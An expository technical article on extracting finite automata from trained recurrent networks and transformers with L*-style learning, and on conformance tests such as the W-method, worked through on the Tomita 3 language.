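# Model-guided conformance testing of automata learned from neural networks

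## Background: learned automata and the problem of checking them

Model-guided conformance testing checks whether a small, readable state machine behaves like a trained neural network. A learning algorithm constructs the machine by running input sequences on the network and recording the outputs. The algorithm can try only finitely many of the infinitely many possible sequences, so the machine it builds is a hypothesis and may be wrong. A tester then uses the hypothesis's states and transitions to guide the search for a sequence on which the hypothesis and the network give different outputs.

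The networks considered here classify sequences. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, computes its output from the whole sequence without carrying a hidden state between steps. Both kinds of network can classify very accurately without providing a rule that a person can read.

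In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) argue that accuracy is not enough to judge a neural network when failures have real consequences, and that explanations of individual predictions do little to characterise the model as a whole. An automaton that reproduces the network's behaviour can serve as a surrogate. An engineer can inspect it by hand or pass it to a model checker, a program that verifies whether every run of a finite-state system has a stated property. In the doctoral thesis *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) writes that both would be practically impossible on the network itself.

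Researchers also extract automata for a scientific reason, to find out what a network has learnt. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained small transformers on simple formal languages and extracted automata from them. They found that a transformer can have perfect sequence accuracy, a common measure in such studies, even when it has learnt the wrong language. Sequence accuracy covers only the sequences in the test set, whereas an automaton specifies an output for every possible sequence. It can therefore be wrong on more sequences, which gives a tester more chances to find an error.

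Researchers disagree about how to extract automata from transformers. Zhang and colleagues, in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024), first trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracted an automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene consider the recurrent network redundant, since a transformer that recognises such a language must in effect compute a state anyway. The disagreement hardly matters for a method that uses only inputs and outputs.

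### States, access sequences and minimality

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite input alphabet I, a transition function δ: Q × I → Q, a start state q₀ and a set F ⊆ Q of accepting states. Each input symbol moves the automaton from its current state to exactly one next state. The automaton accepts a sequence if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state, and its language is the set of sequences it accepts. The regular languages are those that some DFA accepts.

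Muškardin's teaching example is a coffee machine with two inputs, coin and button. It has three states: *unpaid* (the start state), *paid* and *coffee*. A coin leads to *paid* from any state. The button leads from *paid* to *coffee*, and from the other two states to *unpaid*. *Coffee* is the only accepting state, so the language contains exactly the input sequences that end with a cup of coffee. For example, it contains (coin, coin, button) but not (button, coin, coin).

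An access sequence of a state is any input sequence that leads there from the start. The shortest one for *coffee* is coin, button. A characterisation set is a set of input sequences such that every two states give different outputs on at least one of them. Here the empty sequence (written ε) and the single input button form such a set, because ε separates *coffee*, which accepts, from the two states that reject, and button separates *paid* from *unpaid*. A DFA is minimal if no two of its states behave alike on all future inputs. If the machine counted coins in separate states but the count never affected its output, those states would be duplicates, and merging them would not change the language.

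### The running example: Tomita 3

Most experiments in this field use the Tomita languages, seven regular languages from 1982 over a two-letter alphabet. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) points out that they are popular partly because their true automata are available for comparison. Tomita 3 contains every string of 0s and 1s in which no odd-length run of 1s comes directly before an odd-length run of 0s. Its minimal DFA has five states.

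| State | Shortest access sequence | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ε | A | B | accept |
| B | 1 | C | A | accept |
| C | 10 | D | E | reject |
| D | 100 | C | B | accept |
| E | 101 | E | E | reject |

In state B, the current run of 1s has odd length, but the string is still accepted. A 0 then leads to C, where the string is rejected, and a second 0 leads to D, where it is accepted again. If a 1 arrives in C instead, the run of 0s ends at an odd length and the automaton moves to the trap state E, where the string is rejected whatever follows.

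B and D are the hardest states to tell apart. Both are accepting, and a 0 takes both to C. The shortest sequence that distinguishes them is 10. The string 1 leads to B, and adding 10 gives 110, which is accepted because its run of 1s is even. The string 100 leads to D, and adding 10 gives 10010, which is rejected because it ends in a single 1 followed by a single 0. The set {ε, 0, 10} separates every pair of states, so it is a characterisation set and the automaton is minimal.

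Definitions vary a little between papers. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) swaps the two digits and forbids an odd number of 0s followed by an odd number of 1s "as substring". Read literally, this would exclude 001, because it contains 01. The rule has to apply to whole runs, so 001 is allowed because its run of 0s has even length.

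### Angluin's teacher

The usual way of learning such an automaton goes back to Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. Her learner, L*, asks two kinds of question of a teacher who knows the target language, rather than learning from a fixed dataset. An input query (she called it a membership query) asks for the output on one sequence. Once the learner has enough answers to build a complete automaton, it submits that automaton as a hypothesis in an equivalence query, which asks whether the hypothesis and the target agree on every sequence. The teacher either confirms that they do, and learning ends, or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which they differ. The learner uses the counterexample to add at least one state, then repeats the process.

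On Tomita 3, the learner might start with the sequences ε, 0 and 1. All three are in the language, so the first hypothesis has a single accepting state and accepts every sequence, including the counterexample 10, which is not in the language.

Angluin proved that this procedure identifies any regular language exactly, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the target's minimal automaton and the length of the counterexamples. Input queries alone are not enough, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers, as explained in lecture notes from the University of Warsaw. The learner could succeed with only equivalence queries by listing all regular languages and proposing them one by one, but this would be very slow.

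When the target is a neural network, the learner can easily make an input query by resetting the network, feeding in the sequence and recording the output. Nobody can answer the equivalence query, so a procedure called an equivalence oracle has to stand in for the teacher. In practice, the oracle runs a batch of tests and reports whether any of them failed. Muškardin observes that exact learners of this family may differ in efficiency, but all return the same model if the oracle finds every counterexample. The quality of the final automaton therefore depends on the oracle.

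### Why finitely many tests do not settle equivalence

No finite test suite is complete without further assumptions. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) shows this by supposing that the longest test in a suite has length N. A system could then match the hypothesis on every sequence of up to N symbols, differ on longer ones, and still pass every test. In computability terms, equivalence with a black box is undecidable.

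Knowing only that the black box is a finite automaton does not help. A finite automaton can follow Tomita 3 for the first thousand symbols and accept everything afterwards. About five thousand states are enough for it to count to a thousand while tracking Tomita 3's five states.

A finite set of tests is enough if the number of states is bounded. Suppose the hypothesis has n states and the network behaves like an automaton with at most m. If the two differ anywhere, they differ on some sequence of at most n + m − 2 symbols, so testing every sequence up to that length shows whether they are equivalent. To see why, group the states of both automata by their outputs on sequences of length 0, then of length up to 1, up to 2, and so on. Each increase in length either splits a group or changes nothing, and once an increase splits no group, no later increase will split one. The grouping starts with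 two groups, accepting and rejecting, and there can be at most n + m groups, so it is final after at most n + m − 2 increases.

The number of tests grows quickly with m. With the five-state hypothesis for Tomita 3 and m = 5, the tester needs all 511 strings of up to 8 symbols. For m = 10 it needs 16,383 strings, and for m = 50 about 18 quadrillion. The W-method gives the same guarantee with far fewer tests, but their number also grows exponentially in m − n.

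It is also unclear how to choose m. Vaandrager and Melse write that in a black-box setting there is typically no sensible way to keep it small, since every additional Boolean variable in an implementation can double the number of states. Muškardin points out that a system that should have ten states according to its specification may have many more because of bugs, as happened when researchers learned models of implementations of MQTT, a messaging protocol. Similarly, the five states of Tomita 3 describe the labels a network was trained on, but they don't limit how many states are needed to describe the network itself. Recurrent networks are Turing-complete in theory, so there may be no finite automaton that matches the network.

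### Training language, network and hypothesis

The training language, the network and the hypothesis are easy to confuse. The training language is the known set of strings used to label the training data. The network is whatever training on those labels produced. The hypothesis is the learner's current model of the network. The learner never consults the training language, and outside controlled experiments there is usually only data and no known training language.

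Adriaensen and Maene note that an extracted automaton can differ from the target language either because the transformer did not learn the language or because the automaton does not model the transformer correctly. The first happened when they trained transformers on strings of 32 symbols to recognise Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s. On strings of 100 symbols, accuracy over the last ten positions averaged 0.458, no better than guessing between two labels. An automaton that models such a transformer correctly therefore does not recognise Parity.

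With yes/no outputs, each counterexample has exactly one of these two causes. For a given string, the training language, the network and the hypothesis each give "accept" or "reject", so there are four cases, one where all three agree and three where one differs from the other two.

| Which output differs from the other two? | Counterexample? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | None |
| The hypothesis | Yes | Hypothesis error |
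| The network | Yes | Network error |
| The training language | No | Network error that the hypothesis reproduces |

A counterexample is a string that the hypothesis and the network classify differently, so exactly one of them matches the training language on that string. If the network matches, the hypothesis is wrong, as when the one-state hypothesis accepted 10 and the network correctly rejected it. If the hypothesis matches, the network has misclassified the string. Any counterexample to the five-state automaton of Tomita 3 is a network error, because that automaton accepts exactly the training language. The learner then revises the hypothesis to fit the network, and a counterexample to the revised hypothesis can again be an error in either the hypothesis or the network.

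In the last row of the table, the hypothesis reproduces one of the network's mistakes. Because the two agree, no test that compares them will reveal the mistake. Counterexamples are therefore not a complete list of the network's errors.

The argument also depends on the outputs being binary. Adriaensen and Maene extract Moore machines, automata whose states carry one of several labels. With three labels, the training language, the network and the hypothesis can all differ on the same string, so a counterexample can be an error of both the network and the hypothesis.

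Muškardin uses "adversarial inputs" to mean ordinary strings that the network gets wrong because it generalised badly from its training data. The phrase more often means inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier.

### Where the method comes from

Conformance testing, which checks a system against an automaton through the system's inputs and outputs, is older than automata learning. Moore described such testing as a series of thought experiments and included the example of a combination lock, a machine whose difference shows only after one particular input sequence. In 1964, Hennie wrote that the tests became impractical if the implementation might have appreciably more states than the design. In the 1970s, Vasilevskii and Chow independently found what is now called the W-method, which produces a test suite whose size is polynomial in the size of the design when the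 number of extra states is fixed.

Automata learning adopted these conformance tests as a substitute for Angluin's ideal teacher. Conformance testing normally checks a system against an automaton that serves as its specification, whereas automata learning takes the system as correct and checks the hypothesis automaton against it. When the system is a neural network, either can be wrong, since the hypothesis may misdescribe the network and the network may have mislearned its training language.

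Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav made the first prominent use of L* on recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). They answered equivalence queries with the help of the network's hidden states rather than conformance tests, and soon found that some seemingly perfect networks deviated from the target language. Mayr and Yovine later used random sampling instead, which needs no access to the network's internals. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues also treated the network as a black box, but used the current hypothesis to guide their choice of tests. With those tests they refuted automata that both earlier methods had returned as final.

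## Preparing the network and the learning algorithm

Before the learner can send its first query, the tester has to write a wrapper, which is code that connects the learner to the network. According to Muškardin, writing the wrapper and choosing how much detail to keep in the inputs and outputs are together the most labour-intensive part of active automata learning. Mistakes in the wrapper are easy to overlook because the learner receives the network's outputs only through it. The learner therefore builds an automaton of the network and wrapper combined, and a fault in the wrapper can look like something the network has learnt.

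### Reset, step and the input alphabet

For a recurrent network, the wrapper needs two operations, reset and step. Reset sets the hidden state to a fixed starting value. Step feeds the network one symbol and the current hidden state, and returns the network's output and the new hidden state. To answer the input query 10010, the wrapper resets the network and steps through the five symbols. In AALpy, an open-source Python library that Muškardin helped develop, the user writes these operations once and can run any of the library's active learners with them.

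Some software frameworks do not allow stepping, and a transformer has no hidden state to carry forward. In these cases, the wrapper passes in the whole sequence and records one output. Stepping through 10010 would also give the outputs for 1, 10, 100 and 1001, which the learner must otherwise request separately.

If the reset fails, the state left by one query affects the next. Suppose a network has learnt Tomita 3 and the last query was 1. Without a reset, the query 0 continues from there, so the network in effect reads 10 and rejects, although 0 is in the language. Answers that change with the order of the queries are a symptom of this failure.

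A learner that builds a DFA asks for the output on the empty sequence ε to find out whether the start state accepts, but some classifiers give no output before they have read a symbol. If the wrapper returns "reject" for ε by default, the learner needs six states for Tomita 3 instead of five. The extra state is a rejecting start state that the automaton leaves on the first symbol and never enters again. Finding such a start state in a learned automaton is a reason to check the wrapper first.

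The tester must also fix the input alphabet and translate each symbol into the form the network expects. Muškardin used one-hot encoding, in which each symbol becomes a vector with a single one and zeros elsewhere. With two symbols, 0 might become (1, 0) and 1 might become (0, 1). Each symbol must have the same vector as in training. If the wrapper swaps the two vectors, the learner finds an automaton for Tomita 3 with 0 and 1 exchanged, which accepts 10 and rejects 01. This automaton still has five states, and the tester cannot detect the mistake from its size or shape.

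Large alphabets make learning harder because the learner has to explore every symbol from every state. Muškardin warns that learning then becomes "practically infinite". The usual remedy is a mapper, a component between the learner and the network that groups many concrete symbols into a few abstract ones. One of his test languages, balanced parentheses with letters in between, has 28 symbols, which a mapper could reduce to three by treating all letters as one. However, no test could then reveal whether the network handles q differently from z. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses networks whose inputs are vectors of floating-point numbers, where the alphabet may be infinite. It uses passive learning, which works from recorded runs instead of queries.

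### Turning scores into labels

An automaton needs discrete outputs, whereas a network usually computes a score. For a yes/no classifier, the wrapper compares the score with a threshold, which should be the one used to measure the network's accuracy after training. Running the labelled data through the wrapper and comparing the results with the known accuracy is a simple check of the setup so far. Muškardin trained his networks until they classified all training and validation sequences correctly, so a single wrong label on those sequences would point to an error in the wrapper. The check would immediately reveal swapped symbols or a misplaced threshold, but it would reveal an error on the empty sequence ε only if the data contain that sequence.

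Some networks output a number with no natural threshold, as in one track of TAYSIR, a 2023 competition to extract simple models from trained recurrent networks and transformers. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) describe the winning entry in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. It mapped outputs between 0 and 1 to a small set of intervals. They ran the network on the validation sequences, sorted the outputs and cut the sorted list into groups of equal size. Each group became one discrete output, represented by its mean.

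Their example has nine outputs and three groups:

| Interval | Outputs in the group | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | 0.01, 0.015, 0.02 | 0.015 |
| b2 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.45 |
| b3 | 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.833 |

The competition report misprints the first mean as 0.105, but this doesn't affect the rest of the example. The mapper assigns each new output to the interval with the nearest mean, so the outputs 0.01, 0.3, 0.5, 0.99 and 0.2 become b1, b2, b2, b3 and b1. The learner then builds a Moore machine whose states carry these labels. The machine predicts the mean of the interval that labels the state it ends in.

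With few intervals, the predictions are coarse. Even an automaton that always predicts the right interval gives 0.833 where the network gives 0.7. A more serious problem for testing is that differences within an interval disappear. The boundary between b2 and b3 lies at about 0.64, so 0.65 and 0.99 count as the same output, and a test passes even if the hypothesis represents one and the network returns the other. The learning algorithm merges states that differ only in this way, and no equivalence oracle can separate them afterwards, because it also compares labels.

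Nearly equal values on either side of a boundary receive different labels. The boundary between b1 and b2 lies at about 0.23, so 0.23 and 0.24 are labelled differently, and the learner may add states to account for this small difference. Equal-sized groups put most boundaries where the validation outputs are dense, which gives finer resolution for common values. But the mapper then depends on the validation set, and sequences unlike those in it may produce values in the wide gaps between boundaries.

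Using more intervals makes the model more accurate, but the model takes more computation to learn because the learner has to account for more outputs. Muškardin and colleagues used between 10 and 20 intervals for nine of the ten networks and 200 for the other. They assumed that predicting the correct interval matters more than having many intervals, but they report only one setting per network, so their results do not test this assumption.

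### Checking that answers repeat

The learners discussed here assume that the same input sequence always gives the same output. A trained network is normally a fixed function, but the code that runs it may make its output vary. Many networks use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training and continues to do so if the network is left in training mode. Rounding may also vary slightly depending on which other sequences are in the same batch. This changes the output only when a score is very close to a threshold or an interval boundary, which is one more reason to avoid unnecessary boundaries.

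AALpy stops with an error when it observes conflicting outputs, and prints the sequence that caused the conflict. It also caches every answer to avoid running the same query twice. This saves a great deal of time but can hide conflicts. Because AALpy never reruns a cached query, it may detect a conflict only when a longer sequence extends a cached one. If the wrapper passes whole sequences and records one output for each, AALpy may not detect the conflict at all. It is safer to test for conflicts before learning starts, with the cache off, by running the same few hundred sequences twice in different orders. Changing the order also exposes a faulty reset.

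If the answers still vary, the tester can remove the source of randomness or switch to a learner for stochastic systems, which AALpy also provides. Caching the first answer instead would hide the inconsistency and build a chance result into the hypothesis.

### From one state to five on Tomita 3

L* stores the answers to its queries in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the cell holds the network's output on the prefix followed by the suffix. The learner treats two prefixes with identical rows as leading to the same state. The table has a row for the access sequence of each state found so far and a row for each extension of these sequences by one symbol, which shows where the transition on that symbol leads. If an extension's row differs from the rows of all known states, the extension becomes the access sequence of a new state. Once every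 extension's row matches that of a known state, the table is closed and the learner builds the hypothesis from it.

The table starts with the prefix ε, its extensions 0 and 1, and the single column ε. If the network classifies short strings correctly for Tomita 3, all three rows are identical, so the learner proposes the one-state hypothesis described earlier, and the equivalence oracle returns the counterexample 10.

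Angluin's original learner adds every prefix of the counterexample to the table as a row. Rivest and Schapire later showed that adding one suffix as a column is enough, and that a binary search can find this suffix. Let the counterexample w have m symbols. For each i from 0 to m, the first i symbols of w lead the hypothesis to some state. Replacing those symbols with that state's access sequence and keeping the remaining m − i symbols gives a new string, and α(i) is the network's output on that string.

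At i = 0, w is unchanged, so α(0) is the network's output on w. At i = m, only the access sequence of the final state is left, so α(m) is the output that the hypothesis assigns to w. These outputs differ because w is a counterexample, so α(i) ≠ α(i + 1) for some i < m. The symbols of w after position i + 1 are the suffix the learner needs.

For 10, α(0) is the network's output on the whole string, which is reject. For i = 1, the hypothesis has read 1 and is still in its only state, whose access sequence is ε, so the learner replaces 1 with ε and runs the network on 0, which it accepts. The output changes at this first step, and the remaining suffix is 0. The hypothesis sends ε and 1 to the same state, but when 0 is added to each, the network accepts 0 and rejects 10.

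With 0 as a second column, the row of prefix 1 is (accept, reject), which matches no known state. The learner adds it as a state and tries its extensions. The prefixes 10, with row (reject, accept), and 101, with row (reject, reject), are also new. The prefix 100 has the same row as 1, so the learner directs the transition from 10 on input 0 to the state for 1. The table is closed again with four states: A, C, E and one that merges B and D.

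A single counterexample raised the number of states from one to four. The learner used 14 different strings to fill 18 cells because some cells correspond to the same string.

The four-state hypothesis is wrong about 10010. It moves from A to B on 1, to C on 0, back to B on 0, to A on 1, and stays in A on the last 0, so it accepts, whereas the network rejects. These are the outputs at every position, although the binary search needs only two of them:

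| i | Symbols replaced | State in the hypothesis | String run on the network | α(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A | 10010 | reject |
| 1 | 1 | B | 10010 | reject |
| 2 | 10 | C | 10010 | reject |
| 3 | 100 | B | 110 | accept |
| 4 | 1001 | A | 0 | accept |
| 5 | 10010 | A | ε | accept |

The search tries i = 2 and then i = 3, and finds the change between them. Both strings are already in the cache, so this costs no new run of the network. The symbols after position 3 are 10, which becomes the third column. These are the rows of the access sequences once the learner has filled it in:

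| Access sequence | ε | 0 | 10 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | accept | reject | A |
| 1 | accept | reject | accept | B |
| 10 | reject | accept | reject | C |
| 100 | accept | reject | reject | D |
| 101 | reject | reject | reject | E |

The third column separates 100 from 1, so D becomes a separate state. Its extensions 1000 and 1001 have the same rows as C and B, so the table is closed with the five states of Tomita 3. The columns now form the same characterisation set as before, {ε, 0, 10}. In Muškardin's experiments with a network trained on Tomita 3, the first three hypotheses likewise had one, four and five states.

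The suffix always yields at least one new state, because it separates an extension from the only known state it matched. The binary search takes about log₂ m queries, so a counterexample of 1,000 symbols needs around ten. AALpy also offers a method that needs no queries. It removes the longest prefix of the counterexample that already has a row and keeps the rest. On 10 and 10010, this gives the same suffixes as the binary search. On 00010, another counterexample to the first hypothesis, it keeps 0010, whereas the binary search finds 0. A longer suffix lengthens every later query in its column.

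The search is easy to implement incorrectly. Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, call a correct implementation "quite tricky" and add that people have sometimes disputed whether the algorithm itself is correct. The pseudocode in Muškardin's thesis reverses the central comparison. As printed, it returns the empty suffix for both 10 and 10010. Since ε is already a column, the learner would gain nothing and could receive the same counterexample again. A counterexample that adds no state is therefore a sign of a bug in the counterexample processing, or of a network that gives different outputs for the same input.

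### Choosing a learner

L* fills in a whole row for every prefix. KV, an algorithm that Kearns and Vazirani described in a 1994 textbook, arranges the suffixes in a tree, and the answer to each query determines which suffix KV tries next. For Tomita 3, the tree could begin with ε and continue with 0. The answers for these two suffixes identify A, C and E, so only B and D require the third suffix, 10. KV therefore tends to use fewer input queries.

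In exchange, KV relies more on the equivalence oracle, because a counterexample usually adds only one state. Muškardin gives the example of a DFA with 1,000 states, which L* might learn in three rounds from two counterexamples, while KV would take 999 rounds and 998 counterexamples. He compares L* to a breadth-first search of the network's behaviour and KV to a depth-first one. He generally recommends KV for its efficiency, but notes that L* may give more confidence in the result when little testing is possible. This matters for neural networks, where finding a counterexample can take a lot of testing.

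KV's slow growth is useful when the network does not behave like any finite automaton, since the oracle could then keep finding counterexamples forever. With KV, a limit on the number of rounds also roughly limits the number of states. In TAYSIR, Muškardin and colleagues stopped KV after 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds on three networks that showed no regular behaviour. The same limit controls the size of an L* hypothesis much less closely, as the jump from one to four states shows.

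TTT and L# are later alternatives. Muškardin ranks TTT and L* (using Rivest and Schapire's search) as the most efficient. In the worst case both need on the order of kn² + n log m input queries, for k input symbols, n states and a longest counterexample of m symbols. L# also shortens counterexamples by binary search. Kruger notes in *How to handle long counterexamples* that an oracle may return sequences of several thousand symbols, and that irrelevant inputs can remain after L# has shortened them.

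These query counts leave out the equivalence oracle's tests, which usually make up most of the work. The time per query also matters. Muškardin and his co-workers needed about 260 seconds to learn a three-state model of an MQTT implementation, whereas AALpy learns a simulated machine with 2,000 states in about one second. For a large network, the number of runs is therefore likely to matter more than the learner's computing time.

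All these learners arrive at the same automaton if the oracle finds every counterexample, so the choice of learner mainly affects how much work learning takes and which automaton is left if it stops early. Muškardin used L* with every equivalence oracle he compared, as the rival methods already did, so that differences in the results would come from the tests.

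## Exhaustive tests built from the hypothesis

The W-method builds a finite list of tests from the hypothesis and a number k that the tester chooses. If the smallest automaton that gives the same outputs as the network has at most k more states than the hypothesis, the list contains a counterexample whenever one exists.

Each test starts with an access sequence and one more symbol, which together take the hypothesis through one of its transitions. A middle sequence of up to k arbitrary symbols follows, and a sequence from the characterisation set ends the test. The suite contains every combination. For an alphabet I, a set P with one access sequence per state and a characterisation set W, it is

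P · I · I^≤k · W

The dot joins every sequence on its left to every sequence on its right, and I^≤k contains all sequences of at most k symbols, including the empty one. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) uses I^≤k+1 in place of the two middle factors, which lets both be empty. For the Tomita 3 hypotheses, this adds only the test ε, which the learner has already run.

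### What each part detects

Running an access sequence and then one more symbol checks the output after a transition. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (Hierons and Mousavi, 2025) distinguishes output faults, where a transition gives the wrong output, from state-transfer faults, where it leads to the wrong state. If only output faults could occur, covering every transition once would be enough.

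The characterisation set detects state-transfer faults. Suppose a network has learnt Tomita 3 except that a 1 in state B leaves it in B instead of taking it to A. Both states accept, so the network gives the right output on 11. Appending 0 from the characterisation set gives 110, which the five-state hypothesis accepts and this network rejects.

The characterisation set separates only the states of the hypothesis. The network may have another state that responds to every sequence in the set as a known state does, but differs from it on other inputs. The tests include the middle sequences to find such states.

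### A wrong hypothesis that passes every test

The four-state hypothesis for Tomita 3 has this fault. It merges B and D, and {ε, 0} is enough to tell its four states apart. It has eight transitions, so with k = 0 the suite has 16 tests. Suppose the network has learnt Tomita 3 correctly. These are its outputs:

| Access sequence and one symbol | State in the hypothesis | Output | Output with 0 added |
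|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | accept | accept |
| 1 | B | accept | reject |
| 10 | C | reject | accept |
| 11 | A | accept | accept |
| 100 | B | accept | reject |
| 101 | E | reject | reject |
| 1010 | E | reject | reject |
| 1011 | E | reject | reject |

The hypothesis gives the same output in all 16 cases. The tests cover each of the hypothesis's transitions and check the state each one leads to, yet the hypothesis is wrong.

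The suite misses the error because it tests the transition from B on 1 only after the access sequence 1. In the hypothesis, 100 leads to B too, so the suite never tries a 1 after 100. In the network, 100 leads to D, and no test covers the transition from D on 1.

These tests could not have found anything new, because the 16 combinations produce 13 different strings and L* had already run them all to fill its observation table. The same happens whenever the tester builds the suite from the table's own access sequences and columns, since a closed table already contains every transition with every suffix. The search for counterexamples with L* therefore starts at k = 1.

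With k = 1, the middle sequence can be ε, 0 or 1. This gives 48 combinations and 28 different strings, 15 of them new to the learner. Exactly one test fails, the string 10010, which consists of 100, the middle symbol 1 and the suffix 0. This is the counterexample that led the learner to separate B and D. The method was certain to find the error with k = 1 because the network has five states, one more than the hypothesis.

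### Why the tests are enough

A test suite is k-complete if every network that passes it and has at most k more states than the hypothesis is equivalent to the hypothesis. Some papers count all the states instead and call the same suite m-complete, where m = n + k for a hypothesis with n states.

Kruger and colleagues prove that the W-method is k-complete, meaning that any network with at most n + k states that passes every test is equivalent to the hypothesis. Their proof assumes that the hypothesis is minimal, which automata learners ensure.

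The n access sequences lead the hypothesis to n states that respond differently to W. The network gives the same responses, so the sequences lead it to n different states too. At most k of its states remain unreached. While any remain, at least one is a single symbol away from a state already reached. Extending the sequences by every possible symbol therefore reaches at least one new state, and k such extensions are enough to reach them all.

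The proof then pairs each state of the network with the hypothesis state that responds to W in the same way. There is exactly one such state, because no two hypothesis states respond to W alike. Feeding the same symbol to both states in a pair leads to another pair, since the suite also tests W after that symbol. The two start states form a pair, so the network and the hypothesis are in paired states after any input. Their outputs always match because W contains ε.

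The bound on the number of states is needed only to ensure that the tests reach all of the network's states. If the network has more than n + k states, the tests may not reach some of them.

### What the guarantee costs

The five-state hypothesis for Tomita 3 has ten transitions and the characterisation set {ε, 0, 10}. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 middle sequences of up to k symbols, so the suite has 10 × (2^(k+1) − 1) × 3 tests before the tester removes duplicates.

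| k | Largest network covered | Tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 states | 30 | 6 symbols |
| 5 | 10 states | 1,890 | 11 symbols |
| 10 | 15 states | 61,410 | 16 symbols |
| 55 | 60 states | about 2 × 10^18 | 61 symbols |

At a million tests per second, the last suite would take almost 70,000 years.

For k = 0, removing duplicates reduces the 30 tests to 22 strings. A wrapper that steps through strings symbol by symbol can cover all 22 in 12 runs. The number still roughly doubles each time k increases by one.

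For such a small hypothesis, the W-method reduces the number of tests by a factor of only 17 for k = 0, and about 8.5 for large k, compared with trying every string up to the length needed to decide equivalence. The advantage is much greater for larger hypotheses. With 20 states, two symbols and k = 0, trying every string would take about 550 billion tests, whereas the W-method needs at most 760.

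A larger alphabet produces many more middle sequences. With the 28 symbols of Muškardin's balanced-parentheses language, there are 813 middle sequences for k = 2 and nearly 18 million for k = 5. The three-symbol mapper described earlier reduces these counts to 13 and 364, respectively.

### Shorter suites

*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes most later methods as variants of the W-method that mainly change how a test ends. The W-method applies the whole characterisation set after every middle sequence. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) explains that the Wp-method avoids this by giving each state a state identifier, a smaller set with only the sequences needed to tell that state from the others. The Wp-method still applies the full set to the states it reaches with up to k extra symbols, and uses the identifiers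 only after the last step.

The HSI method uses state identifiers throughout. To keep the guarantee, it requires the identifiers of any two states to share a sequence that separates them. In the five-state automaton, only B and D need the sequence 10, which reduces the suite for k = 0 from 30 tests to 23. For large k the saving approaches a third, because most sequences end in the trap state E, which needs only two suffixes. At k = 55, the suite still has about 1.4 × 10^18 tests.

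An adaptive distinguishing sequence, in which the tester chooses each input after seeing the previous output, can save more because one run identifies the state. The four-state hypothesis has such a sequence, since the current output and the output after one 0 determine the state. The five-state automaton has none. If its current output is accept, the state is A, B or D. A 0 takes both B and D to C, and a 1 takes both A and D to B, so after either input, two of the possible starting states can no longer be told apart. For such cases, the hybrid ADS method adds ordinary separating sequences.

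None of these methods reduces the number of middle sequences. Kruger and colleagues reduce it by restricting which symbols the sequences may contain. In their example, a coffee machine takes four inputs, two of which, *espresso* and *tea*, never change the hypothesis's state. Leaving them out of the middle part cuts the suite for k = 2 from 112 tests to 12. The reduced suite is complete only if those inputs are irrelevant in the real system too, which nobody can check from the outside. The tester therefore keeps several suites and draws more often from those that have produced counterexamples before.

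In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) shorten the tests. In many network protocols, every message after a fatal error produces another error, so a test can stop at the first one. They prove that, for systems whose errors are permanent, the shortened suite detects the same faults as the original.

For Tomita 3 at k = 10, about 78% of the tests enter the trap state before the final suffix begins, so most of the suite checks whether the network keeps rejecting. Rejection is not always permanent in this language, which excludes 10 and includes 100. Every continuation of 101 should be rejected, but whether a trained network does so is one of the things the tester wants to know, and dropping the tests that enter the trap state would remove the ones that could reveal a failure.

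### Counting steps instead of states

Vaandrager and Melse keep the tests but assume a limit on how far away the network's extra states are, instead of on how many there are. They assume that every state of the network can be reached with a sequence from A, the set of access sequences, followed by at most k more symbols. A suite is k-A-complete if every network that satisfies this assumption and passes the suite is equivalent to the hypothesis. The definition also covers networks of any size in which two of the access sequences lead to equivalent states.

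The proof above also gives the stronger guarantee for the W-method. It uses the limit on the number of states only to show that k extra symbols reach every state, which the new assumption provides directly. If two access sequences lead to equivalent states in the network, the network responds to W the same way after both, but the hypothesis does not, so a test fails. Vaandrager and Melse prove that suites from the Wp, HSI and both ADS methods are also k-A-complete.

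The number of states within k symbols can grow exponentially with k, so the same tests cover much larger networks. For an alphabet of l symbols, the bound is

n + (1 + l + … + l^(k−1)) × (nl − n + 1)

Vaandrager and Melse apply the new guarantee to a learned model of the FreeBSD TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs. For k = 2, the older guarantee covers systems with up to 57 states, and the new one covers some with up to 9,309. For Tomita 3, the new guarantee covers some systems with up to 5 + 6 × (2^k − 1) states, which is 95 for k = 4. The 930 tests in the suite for k = 4 are enough for a 60-state network if none of its states lies more than four symbols beyond an access sequence. Without that condition, the guarantee requires 2 × 10^18 tests.

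Some of the methods that produce the shortest suites, including H, SPY and SPYH, lose this advantage because their m-complete suites are not always k-A-complete. For example, one suite of five tests for a two-state turnstile detects every faulty turnstile with up to three states, but misses a five-state one whose extra states are all a single step away. A shorter suite with the same nominal k can therefore detect fewer faults.

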